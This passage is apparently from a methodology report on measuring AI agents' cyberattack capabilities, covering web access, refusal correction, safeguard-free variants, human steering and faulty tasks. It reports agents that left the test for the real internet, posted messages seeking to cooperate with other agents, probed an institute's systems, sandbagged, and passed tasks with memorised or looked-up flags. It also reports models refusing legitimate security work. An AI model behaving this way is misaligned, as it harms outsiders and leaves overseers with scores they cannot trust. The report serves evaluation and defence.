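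AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of the test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went outside the task in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The prompt didn't prohibit this use of the internet. AISI says it can't be certain when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

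The actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran might have blocked the behaviour sooner.

The incident also broke the independence between runs that pass@k requires. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. Resetting the practice network between runs doesn't prevent this if an agent can leave notes on the internet.

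AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its practice networks. Its security checks caught this case, but a university group or small company with the same setup might have missed it.

### The choices left to a tester

The tester can give the agent a filtered copy of the web and no other connection. The copy holds manuals, general guides and software packages, plus advisories if the assumed attacker would have them. Every model then has the same pages available, even in a rerun a year later, and the agents can't contact outsiders. Solutions to the puzzles are hard to filter out. In *CTFusion*, the agent found them on a large code-hosting site, in a competition archive and on personal blogs. Blocking the code-hosting site would also remove many useful tools, so it is better to check individual pages. Searching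 the stored copy for the flags and puzzle names before the first run is an easy start, though it will miss write-ups that contain neither.

With **logged access**, the agent reaches the live web through a proxy, a program that records every request and can refuse some. A proxy that only fetches pages, and can't post or log in, would probably have prevented most of what happened at AISI. It can't guarantee safety, because fetching a page can trigger an action on a badly built site. The tester should read the log and report the score with and without tasks the agent solved after looking up the answer. Reading the log afterwards doesn't protect outsiders, so the proxy also needs rules that block requests as they happen.

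New, unpublished tasks remove the need to hunt for leaked answers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI supplemented ExploitBench, which uses older flaws, with a test built from recent ones. CTFusion uses live competitions. All its agents share one team account, and it forwards only the first correct flag for each puzzle, so they barely affect the scoreboard. Each agent still sees a puzzle as unsolved until it finds the flag itself.

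Tasks can also be new because nobody knows the answer yet. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which sets security goals on real software and hardware without planted flaws or a planned route. GPT-6 Astra did better there than GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved. Wang and colleagues had agents search the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 found seven, four of which GPT-5 also found.

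New tasks have their own drawbacks. Nobody knows how many flaws those 431 projects contain, so researchers can count the discoveries but not calculate a success rate, and people had to confirm each discovery. A live competition can't be repeated, so CTFusion had too few runs for reliable confidence intervals. New tasks also don't protect outsiders from an agent with open internet access, which can do the same damage whether or not a solution exists online.

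The safest way to measure a model's best performance is therefore to use new tasks and a filtered copy of the web. Testers who have only old tasks can run them once without a network and once with the filtered copy. If the score is higher with the copy, the log of pages the agent opened will help show whether it used manuals or a write-up the filter missed.

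## Refusals, authorization wording and helpful-only variants

Safeguards can change a score more than missing information does. In *Beyond Success Rate*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of Cybench. It solved 87.2% in later runs, after the researchers' account had passed an OpenAI verification check.

### Three layers that can stop an agent

| Layer | How it works | What the log usually shows |
|---|---|---|
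| The model's own refusal | Training makes the model decline some requests | Text that declines the task, with no tool call |
| Provider classifiers | Separate filters screen requests and activity, and can block a reply | A content-filter code, or a reply that breaks off |
| Account restrictions | The provider decides which models and safeguards each account gets | Often nothing |

OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to GPT-6 Astra on accounts that it considers higher risk, so an account restriction can look like an ordinary refusal. Sending attack tasks all day might make an account look risky. The logs in *Beyond Success Rate* didn't record the account's status, so the two Sol results would seem to come from the same setup to anyone who had only the logs.

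### Recognising a refusal in the log

The harness in *Beyond Success Rate* detected a refusal when the provider returned a content-filter code, or when a reply had no tool call and matched a list of phrases about apology, inability or policy. It counted a failed run as a refusal if the run contained a filter code or ended with such a reply. The phrase list can match replies that aren't refusals, because an agent that has run out of ideas may also write that it is unable to continue.

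Provider outages can look like refusals too. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same practice server. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the whole attack in 61 runs, and overload errors from Anthropic's service cut short the other 39. An earlier draft counted those errors as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 42%, but the full logs showed that the model had not refused.

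Partial compliance is harder to detect than an outright refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard refusals, soft refusals that deflect the request (for example by recommending a professional), and degraded assistance (generic guidance without usable detail). An agent may also start the work and then stop. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) excludes GPT-5.4 from one agent setup because the model repeatedly stopped partway through, describing the security test itself as a cyber risk.

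A model can also reduce its effort without saying so, by making a few shallow attempts and then declaring the task finished. This gets scored as inability, and the log looks much like that of a run cut short by a bad stopping rule. To check for it, a tester can compare the number of tool calls with the number the model makes on equally long tasks that don't sound like cyberattacks. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do so undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

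### Correcting a score for refusals

If a model never succeeds in a run that it refuses, then

observed success = share of runs in which the model engages × success when it engages

Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its runs and refuses in 40%. It engages in the other 60%, so its success rate in those runs is 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%.

That 50% covers only the runs that the model attempted, so it is a good estimate of the score without refusals only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the others. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs are on easy tasks and 50 on hard ones, and that all 40 refusals fall on the hard tasks. The model succeeds in 29 of the 50 easy runs (58%) and 1 of the 10 hard runs it attempts (10%), so its observed score is still 30%. At those success rates, it would have scored about 34% if it had attempted every run. If the refusals fall on easier tasks instead, the formula underestimates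 the score without refusals. Without any assumption about the refused runs, a tester can say only that this score lies between 30%, if all of them would have failed, and 70%, if all would have succeeded.

Refusals are probably more common in some parts of an attack than in others. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that splits a test attack into stages, found refusals only in the stages where the model had to write or revise an exploit.

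*Beyond Success Rate* reports two sets of Cybench runs, one before and one after OpenAI's verification, with 117 runs per model in each set. These allow a rough check of the formula on real data.

| Model | Score before verification | Runs refused before | Formula's estimate without refusals | Score after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 98.7% | 85.5% |
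| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 86.9% | 72.6% |

The formula's estimate is about 13 points above the later score for both Sol and Terra. Sol's gap could be luck, because it engaged in only 11 runs and solved all of them, which a model with a true solve rate of 87% would do about one time in five. Terra solved 77 of the 78 runs that didn't count as refusals, which is very unlikely if its true solve rate was 85.5%. Either the puzzles it refused were harder, or the detector counted some failed attempts as refusals.

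The comparison isn't fully controlled, because other things may have changed between the two sets of runs. Luna's later score is below 79.5%, the score it would have had even if every refused run had failed. All three models also lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS v1, a defensive test in which agents investigate security logs, although they had refused nothing there before verification. The researchers list the date and the provider's systems as possible causes and don't attribute the differences to verification alone. Changes of that size couldn't explain most of Sol's 78-point rise on Cybench.

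When a model refuses every run, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs before making any tool calls. Its 0% score doesn't measure its skill at these puzzles, and the same model earned 88.4% of the points on BOTS v1.

### How often models refuse cyber tests

Measured refusal rates range from zero to 100%, and many of the highest come from the newest closed models. *PentestEval*, which tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, counted 6 refusals in 648 first attempts at writing or revising exploits (0.9%). Erdem recorded no lasting refusals from four models, also older, but his harness answered an early refusal with a follow-up message, so the count leaves out any refusal that the message overcame. On Cybench in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 4% of runs, GPT-5.5 6%, Terra 33% and Sol 91%, while the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash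 refused none.

A model's refusal rate can differ greatly between tests, so a rate from one benchmark is a poor basis for correcting a score on another. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 web-security tasks, five times each, in the same harness. When the target was a bare practice page with an address that looked like a real organisation's, refusal rates ranged from 3% to 100%. When the same kinds of flaws were in realistic websites, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from refusing every run to refusing none, while GPT-5.2 still refused 62% of runs.

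Some evidence comes from companies with an interest in the result. Dahiya and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five, and they use this to argue for specialised models like the two they built and tested alongside it. The refusals are plausible, but five runs give only a rough estimate of how often they happen.

How the harness handles a refusal also affects the score. The harness in *Beyond Success Rate* normally ended the run at the first refusal it detected and scored whatever the agent had produced. *PentestEval* reran refused cases with the same input and didn't count the refusals as failures. Rerunning works for testing skill, but it would overstate what a user who gives up after one refusal can get.

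### Stating that the work is authorized

The available comparisons don't show that authorization wording in the prompt generally reduces refusals. Many testers include it on the assumption that it does.

Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting soft refusals and degraded assistance. They refused 21.8% of the requests that included a sign of authorization and 11.6% of the others. This difference could have arisen because students mentioned authorization when a request was sensitive, so the researchers also rewrote requests to remove the mention of authorization. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

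The rewriting experiment is better evidence than the raw comparison, but it has weaknesses. If the researchers rewrote only requests the models had refused, part of the fall in refusals could come from asking a second time. The overall rates imply that only about 6% of the requests mentioned authorization. The models date from 2024, and each conversation had only one turn, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

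*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that found a larger effect on one task, repairing known flaws in Java programs. It tested Google's open model Gemma 4 on 59 flaws, changing the description of the work while keeping the code and task the same. Gemma produced usable patches for 32 flaws with neutral wording, 13 when the prompt added that the review was authorized, and 8 when the prompt instead used professional security terms. A public copy of Gemma, altered to suppress refusals, produced 40 usable patches with neutral wording and averaged 40 with the other two wordings, so the drop seems to come from the original model's safety training.

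On a task that asked for the type of flaw, the authorization wording lowered Gemma's accuracy from 23.0% to 17.3% but raised that of the Chinese open model Qwen from 12.0% to 14.5%. The models nearly always gave a usable answer in these tasks, so a tester who only counted refusals would have missed these changes.

Both studies concern defensive requests, and neither tested agents that carry out attacks. Erdem's 400 attack runs all used an authorization framing, so they can't show whether it made a difference. Testers should therefore try practice tasks with and without the framing, and choose one version before the scored runs.

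### Tests with safeguards removed

Switching off classifiers and using a helpful-only variant remove different safeguards. AISI switched off the providers' classifiers in its July 2026 tests to assess maximum capability, and says this has been common practice in evaluations of leading models. A model without classifiers can still refuse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue, the company's access tier for approved defenders, removes the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol will still decline some requests, such as testing systems in live use. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.

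SecurityBrief UK gives OpenAI's own figures for how often each configuration completed a set of advanced cyber requests:

| Configuration | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests, so Sol's own refusals probably explain nearly all of those it didn't complete. A test with classifiers off can therefore still badly understate what a model could do. GPT-5.5-Cyber left more than 40% of the requests uncompleted, so testers should count refusals even when they use a variant built to refuse less. The Cybench puzzles may be different, since Sol's score on them rose sharply after account verification. The published counts combine filter codes with the model's own refusals, so they don't show whether the filters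 or the model stopped the work.

Developers also run models with reduced refusals in internal tests, which can be dangerous. According to ThreatDown, the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an OpenAI cyber test that used such models. Testers who remove safeguards from a model need stronger isolation around it.

Most outsiders can't run these tests on the strongest closed models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026. A university group with an ordinary account can't switch off the provider's classifiers and may not know which refusal boundary applies to it. The group could publish a score near zero for a model that a government institute finds highly capable, and both results would be correct for their setups. Outside testers who do get access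 don't always describe it. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its FrontierCyber tests, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The published account omits which safeguards were active for either model. If Sol refused more often than Astra, part of the gap reflects refusals rather than skill.

### Whether the variant has the same skill

A helpful-only variant is a good stand-in for the released model only if removing the refusals didn't change its skill, and extra training can add skill. Neowin reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. Fewer refusals may explain some of that gap, but OpenAI built the Cyber model for security work, so we can't infer from its score how GPT-5.5 would have done without refusals. This matters less for a threshold decision, because an attacker with enough access could also train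 a model for security work.

Removing refusals can also reduce skill. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared models with copies altered to remove refusals, and neither version was better on every task. Both altered models were better at pointing to the flawed line of code, although their accuracy remained low. Gemma's top guess was right 10.1% of the time after the alteration and 9.0% before it. On repairs in three programming languages with neutral wording, the original Gemma fully succeeded in 15 of 195 cases and the altered copy in 10, a difference that could be due to chance. People outside the companies that made the models did the alterations, so a developer's own helpful-only variant might preserve skill better.

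A tester with access to both the released model and its helpful-only variant can check whether they differ in capability by running both on security tasks that the released model never refuses, with the same harness and budget. If their scores are similar, the variant is probably a fair substitute on the tasks that the released model does refuse.

### What a public user can get

A refusal counts as a failure in a test of what a public user can get from a model, but in a test of capability it is missing data. Sol's 9.4% is a fair measure of what an unverified account gets if it tries each puzzle once and stops at the first refusal, but it is a very poor measure of Sol's capability.

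The 9.4% isn't the most that a public user could get either, because some users will pass the account check and others will keep trying. Measuring how well safeguards withstand persistent users takes a separate test. On OpenAI's set of adversarial cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. The Astra system card also describes a stricter measure for repeated attacks, a version of pass@k for defenders, in which a model passes at a given number of attempts only if it withholds harmful help in all of them. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and account checks add further protection.

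One design could address both questions with the same runs. In a test of whether Astra would cheat, OpenAI ran its safeguards in observation-only mode, in which classifiers could record what they would have blocked without interfering. A tester using this mode could report the success rate over all runs and the share of runs that succeeded without doing anything the classifiers would have blocked. The second figure would only estimate success with active safeguards, because a blocked agent may find another way to finish the task. The first figure could still understate capability, because the model may refuse on its own.

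For open-weight models, the two questions have nearly the same answer. AISI notes that anyone can remove these models' safeguards and that developers can't withdraw the models once they are released. A test that counted an open-weight model's refusals as failures would measure only what the model does for users who leave it unmodified.

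## Fully autonomous runs and runs steered by experts

Most of the scores so far come from agents that worked alone, but real attackers can step in at any time. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a real campaign in which an agent built on Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the work with little human direction. Testers therefore have to decide how much a person may help the agent, and their choice changes what the score measures.

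### Four degrees of human involvement

| Mode | What the person does | What the score measures | Attacker it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | States the objective and the rules, then leaves the agent alone | Whether the agent can plan and carry out the whole task | Someone without security skills, or someone attacking many targets at once |
| Goal with subtasks or hints | Writes questions or clues before the run | Whether the agent can do the task once someone has done part of the planning | Someone with inside information or an expert's plan |
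| Occasional correction | Watches the run and steps in when the agent gets stuck | What the agent achieves with a little expert time | A skilled criminal supervising several agents |
| Model as assistant | Leads the work and asks the model for code, explanations or ideas | How much that person gains from the model | A person working closely on one target |

A hint that the tester wrote beforehand isn't expert steering but part of the prompt, and every model can get the same one.

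A run can still be autonomous when a person takes part throughout. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested an older version of PentestGPT, a harness for test attacks. An operator typed in each command the model proposed and passed back the full output. Written rules barred the operator from choosing actions, correcting the model or changing the plan. The operator could stop a command only after 30 minutes, or sooner if its output showed that it kept failing. With the open model Kimi K2.5, this system finished one of three practice machines, while a newer, fully automatic version with Claude Opus 4.8 finished all three. The model, harness and memory design all changed between the two systems, so the result doesn't show whether the human relay made any difference.

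Goal-only runs also differ in how much information the goal includes. Irregular gave three 2025 models ten web challenges, and they solved nine when each challenge named one website. When the agents got only the domain that hosted all ten sites, they solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between sites and rarely followed a promising lead far enough, so naming the website had helped them.

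### Cybench's guided runs

In 2024, *Cybench* compared runs where the agent received only the goal with runs where it was led through subtasks. Each subtask is a question about one step of the solution, and the last always asks for the flag. For a puzzle about a login page, the questions asked which file held the account details, which file held the flaw, which operator in the code was at fault and what type of value would get past the check. GPT-4o named the wrong file for the flaw but still recovered the flag.

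The researchers ran eight models on all 40 puzzles in both modes. The guided count includes a puzzle only if the model answered the final question, while the last column gives credit for each question the model answered.

| Model | Solved with goal only | Solved with subtasks | Share of subtasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 36.8% |
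| o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 8.2% |

The researchers concluded that a puzzle's difficulty for humans predicted its difficulty for agents well, with or without guidance. No model working alone solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, models solved only one harder puzzle, which had taken humans 52 minutes. The researchers also presented subtasks as a way to give partial credit, since most puzzles were too hard for the models of the time.

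The partial credit was probably more useful than the solve counts. Across all eight models, guidance raised the number of solves only from 31 to 35, and three models did slightly worse with it, so the changes could easily be luck. The share of subtasks answered differed much more clearly between models. Although o1-preview solved only four puzzles, it answered a larger share of the subtasks than any other model. Newer models solve nearly all of Cybench without guidance, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

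### AISI's search of its own cloud systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the institute's research platform that held no real data. The assumed attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other researchers' data or login credentials. AISI's staff tried three methods with several leading models:

| Method | Human effort | Outcome |
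|---|---|---|
| A coding agent reviews the source code | Little to start, but the most in total, because experienced engineers had to sort the reports | The most reports rated "high" or "critical", many of them exaggerated or impossible to exploit |
| An agent probes the running system alone | Engineers built an automated test beforehand | A five-step route to other users' data |
| A security researcher leads the model | The researcher approved every action and followed the best leads by hand | The same underlying misconfiguration |

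AISI concluded that the methods with more human investment gave "more conclusive and actionable results", but this doesn't show that steering helps. The high-investment group includes the automated probe, which found the same flaw as the researcher-led attack with nobody guiding it. A likelier explanation is that both methods allowed testing on a live system, while the code review could only identify a suspected flaw. AISI doesn't give hours or numbers of confirmed findings for each method, so the study can't show how much the researcher's guidance added.

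A low-effort setup can be expensive, since the time the engineers spent on false alarms probably cost more than the tokens for the whole project.

### The same model alone and with help

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, came closest to a direct comparison of autonomous and expert-steered runs. They held a 24-hour university competition with 17 new puzzles and ran four agent harnesses on them. The best performer, a proprietary security agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 puzzles alone and would have placed second among the human teams. Its developers then guided it on the five puzzles it had failed. Together they solved two more, which would have put the agent first.

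The two extra solves added 800 points. Puzzles were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, so these were one easy puzzle and one medium one. Some of the gain may be luck, because the developers retried only failures and did not give the agent another unaided attempt for comparison. If the agent had a 20% chance of solving each of the five puzzles on another unaided attempt, it would have solved at least two of them about a quarter of the time. Retrying only failures also meant that steering could not lower the score, although bad advice might have spoiled some of the 12 successes if they had been retried too.

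Tang and colleagues describe one of the two solves in detail. The puzzle was a graphical program that the agent's text-only machine couldn't open, and the agent had used up its budget trying to run it. The operator told it to analyse the code instead, supplied a word list that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested reading more of the program. The advice to change approach was expert steering, but supplying the word list repaired the test environment, which a tester could have done before a goal-only run.

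Lin and colleagues tested whether hints would help their ARTEMIS harness find four flaws in a university network that human professionals had found and it had missed. They ran GPT-5 in ARTEMIS once for each flaw at each of five hint levels, for up to two hours per run. According to their table, the agent found three of the four flaws with the most detailed hints, two each with medium and slight hints, none with general information and one with only the name of the machine. They concluded that the agent struggled to spot the right pattern but could exploit a flaw once it knew where to look.

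That conclusion is plausible but rests on 20 runs. The table lists one flaw under the run given only the machine's name, but according to the text, the agent found it with detailed hints. If the text is right, the counts become four, two, two, none and none, a much tidier trend. Repeated runs at each level would have kept one misplaced result from mattering this much.

Two RAND studies compare people using chatbots with an agent working nearly alone, but they used different models. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people of limited or moderate skill attempted three attack chains, half of them using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AI access mostly made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody finished the harder chains. In RAND's later test, Claude Code solved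 the same challenges with the newer Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Newer models and a better harness could both explain that result, so the two studies don't show that people limited the AI's performance.

### Why steered scores are hard to compare

A steered score depends on the operator as well as the model. In Tang and colleagues' competition, 41 participants could use Claude models through a chat assistant. Those with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to it, and those with little experience in 27%. Participants usually ran suggested commands within seconds and rejected fewer than 1% of them, so many were hardly steering. SecurityBrief UK reports a similar split in a competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of them using AI agents. Output among elite teams rose by up to 4.1 times, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Hack The Box, which organised the competition,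 describes the AI teams in its report *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* as having humans in the loop, so its results combine the humans' skill with the agents'.

Hints can leak the solution. Cybench's login questions revealed that someone could bypass the check and that the type of value mattered, which is most of the insight needed to solve the puzzle. An operator who has read the solution can also leak it unintentionally by encouraging the agent when it gets closer. Operators should therefore work on puzzles they haven't seen, and someone who knows the solution should check their messages for leaks afterwards.

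Cost is also easy to undercount because some figures, such as Irregular's cost per success, leave out payment to any human in the loop. Lin and colleagues estimate that a professional tester costs $60 an hour. The best agent run in Tang and colleagues' competition took about four hours and cost roughly $95 in model fees, so paying a professional at that rate to watch the whole run would have added about $240.

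Researchers have no shared way to count interventions. RAND mentions "minimal human oversight" to deal with stuck processes, and IAPS gives a percentage of the whole campaign. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of people working with agents on tasks outside security, uses the ratio of human participation to total steps. With GPT-4.1, that ratio rose from 0.07 to 0.14 on research tasks when the simulated user took more initiative. More help sometimes made results worse because it came too early or distracted the agent. The ratio is easy to calculate but would count a one-word approval the same as a hint that solves the task.

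### What to log

| What to record | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| The operator's experience with security and with AI agents, and whether they knew the solution | How much of the score could come from the operator |
| The written rules on when the operator may step in | Whether another team could run the same test |
| The full text of each intervention, with the time, turn and tokens used so far | When the agent needed help |
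| Its type: approval, repair of the setup, information, change of direction, or work by hand | Whether the help replaced a skill under test |
| Whether the agent asked for help or the operator interrupted | Whether an unsupervised agent would have noticed the problem |
| The operator's minutes, including time spent reading | The human cost of a success |
| Progress before the first intervention that did more than approve an action | What the agent had achieved alone |

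The last entry gives a rough autonomous score from the same run, but that score is censored because the agent might have recovered without help. Testers can check this by saving the state of a stuck run and continuing it several times with the hint and several times without. This compares the two modes from the same starting point, which none of the studies above did.

Recording operator minutes also lets evaluators calculate how much expert time a model saves. If an expert spends 12 minutes on each of ten runs and six succeed, each success takes 20 minutes of expert time. If the same expert needs four hours to do the task without the model, the model cuts expert time per success by a factor of 12. Without the four-hour figure, a reader can't tell whether the model contributed much or the expert did nearly everything.

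### Which mode should decide a safety threshold

One argument for goal-only runs is that experts are scarce, so a model that needs a skilled supervisor can attack only as many targets as there are supervisors. OpenAI's Critical threshold reflects this concern by covering models that work without human help. Goal-only runs are also easier to repeat. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a private benchmark of multi-stage attacks, adds that a model able to run a campaign alone could also guide a minimally skilled user through one. That seems likely, but the draft describing it reports no trial with such users.

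The opposing view is that a model can be dangerous long before it can work alone. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports that only one of 18 models could carry out a complete attack, but argues that a complete attack is the wrong threshold for danger, because a model that handles part of one already saves attackers time and expertise. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that agents lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. A test that scores only the final goal counts such a run as a failure, even if one sentence from an expert would have let the agent succeed.

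The disagreement over whether to use autonomous or expert-steered runs is mainly about which attackers a threshold should cover. Runs in which the model is given only a goal suit a threshold about automation. A threshold about helping skilled attackers needs steered runs and a control group of experts working without the model, since an expert's success with the model is weak evidence of what the model adds if the expert could have done the attack anyway.

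Testers can start with goal-only runs in either case, because a model that completes the attack alone will also be useful to an expert. AISI says that human steering could improve even its Zero Energy results. If the goal-only runs fail, an expert should continue them from where they stalled before the tester concludes that the model is below the threshold. If a few minutes of general advice are enough to finish the attack, the developer should assume that skilled attackers can already do the same, and that a better harness might soon make the advice unnecessary.

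## Checking for broken tasks, harness faults and false successes

In Tang and colleagues' competition, a human operator noticed that a firewall had blocked a word list the agent needed. In an unattended run, nobody notices such a fault, and it counts as a failure of the model. Other faults let an agent pass without doing the task. Both kinds are probably common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI auditor to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in many fields and found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The figure is rough because the auditor can make mistakes.

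| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Sign in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Task with no possible solution | Lowers it | Every model fails, whatever the budget |
| Dead or unreachable service | Lowers it | Connection errors from the first turn |
| Missing file or program | Lowers it | The agent searches for something the task mentions |
| Time limit too short for a slow server | Lowers it | Repeated time-outs |
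| Grader that rejects right answers | Lowers it | A correct answer in an unexpected format |
| Flag in a readable place | Raises it | Success after a few turns with no attack |
| Easier route than the planned one | Raises it | Success without using the intended flaw |
| Solution within reach | Raises it | The agent opens a write-up or solution file |
| Grader that accepts too much | Raises it | A pass for something the agent didn't achieve |

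A harness fault usually makes a run fail, but it can also lead to a false success. Milner and colleagues describe two CTF runs that a flag-matching grader records as solved even though the agent couldn't reach the target. In one, the agent failed to download the program it was meant to run, called the puzzle well known and wrote down the correct flag. In the other, the agent found the competition organisers' published solution online.

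### When the task is at fault

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that no model could solve because AISI had misconfigured it. One model kept trying and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. A broken task can therefore lead a persistent agent to act outside the task's limits, as a faulty prompt may have done in AISI's later live-internet incident.

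Most broken tasks lower the score. Outside security, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, and had lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) repaired a benchmark of data-processing work, and one agent's score rose from 22.7% to 32.5%. The score of a second agent with the same model rose from 20.2% to 32.5%, so the apparent difference between the two harnesses came from the faults.

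Nobody knows how many of the 898 tasks in *ExploitGym* are solvable. The researchers don't have a working exploit for every flaw, and they say some flaws may be impossible to exploit. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157, and all the tested models together, including some six-hour runs, exploited 239. Mythos Preview's share of the solvable tasks could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if every task is solvable, to 66%, if only those 239 are. It's also hard to tell whether an agent was wrong to give up. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable, and for some flaws they may have been right.

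A few faulty tasks matter most when scores are near the top of the scale. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that several companies now claim more than 90% on CyberGym's main setting. It attributes some of the remaining failures to harness limits or to descriptions of the flaw that don't match the fix. The company gives no counts, but it reasonably argues that a gap between 90% and 95% may reflect little difference in real skill.

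A harness can hide why a model failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports on 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 CTF tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of the same refusal. The model submitted most of these refusals as flags, so the harness marked each one wrong and prompted the model to continue. The model called the flag submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI first noticed the refusals while reading a sample of failed runs, and a plot of transcript lengths then showed how common they were.

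### The right flag by another route

*ExploitGym* gives the agent one known flaw per task and counts a success only if the agent captures the flag and uses that flaw.

| Model | Flags captured | Intended flaw exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for GPT-5.5, but its own counts give 57.1%.)

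Many of the excluded runs were real attacks. Usually the agent found a more powerful flaw close to the given one and switched to it. In a few cases it decided that the given flaw was useless and searched the program for others. The flag count is therefore a better measure of whether a model can break into a program, while the stricter count is more useful for judging how dangerous one particular flaw is. The choice of count also affects the gap between models. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 tasks on flags and by 37 on intended flaws.

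The stricter count depends on AI judges that read each transcript and decide which flaw the agent used. The researchers compared two judges with human experts on 58 successful runs. Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used another flaw. Only the Claude judge checked Mythos Preview's runs. If the judge's error rate was the same there, about five of the 157 successes used the wrong flaw, too few to change the ranking.

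Milner and colleagues applied a similar test, which they call CTF-ABACUS, to their 1,435 attempts at CTF puzzles. After excluding 47 runs they couldn't evaluate, they traced the origin of 1,056 recovered flags. In 72.9% of cases, an executed attack preceded the flag. Human reviewers credited another 10.9% to the model's own reasoning, and the remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Of these unsupported flags, 151 were exposed in the environment and 17 came from memory or an outside source. For these benchmarks, cleaning up the environment would remove far more false successes than blocking the web.

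If only executed attacks count, every model's score falls by 17.4 to 22.6, apparently in percentage points, and the models' ranking changes somewhat. If flags credited to reasoning also count as solves, the average loss is about 12 points. That loss may still be slightly too high, because security researchers who re-judged a sample agreed with only 86.7% of the verdicts of no exploit.

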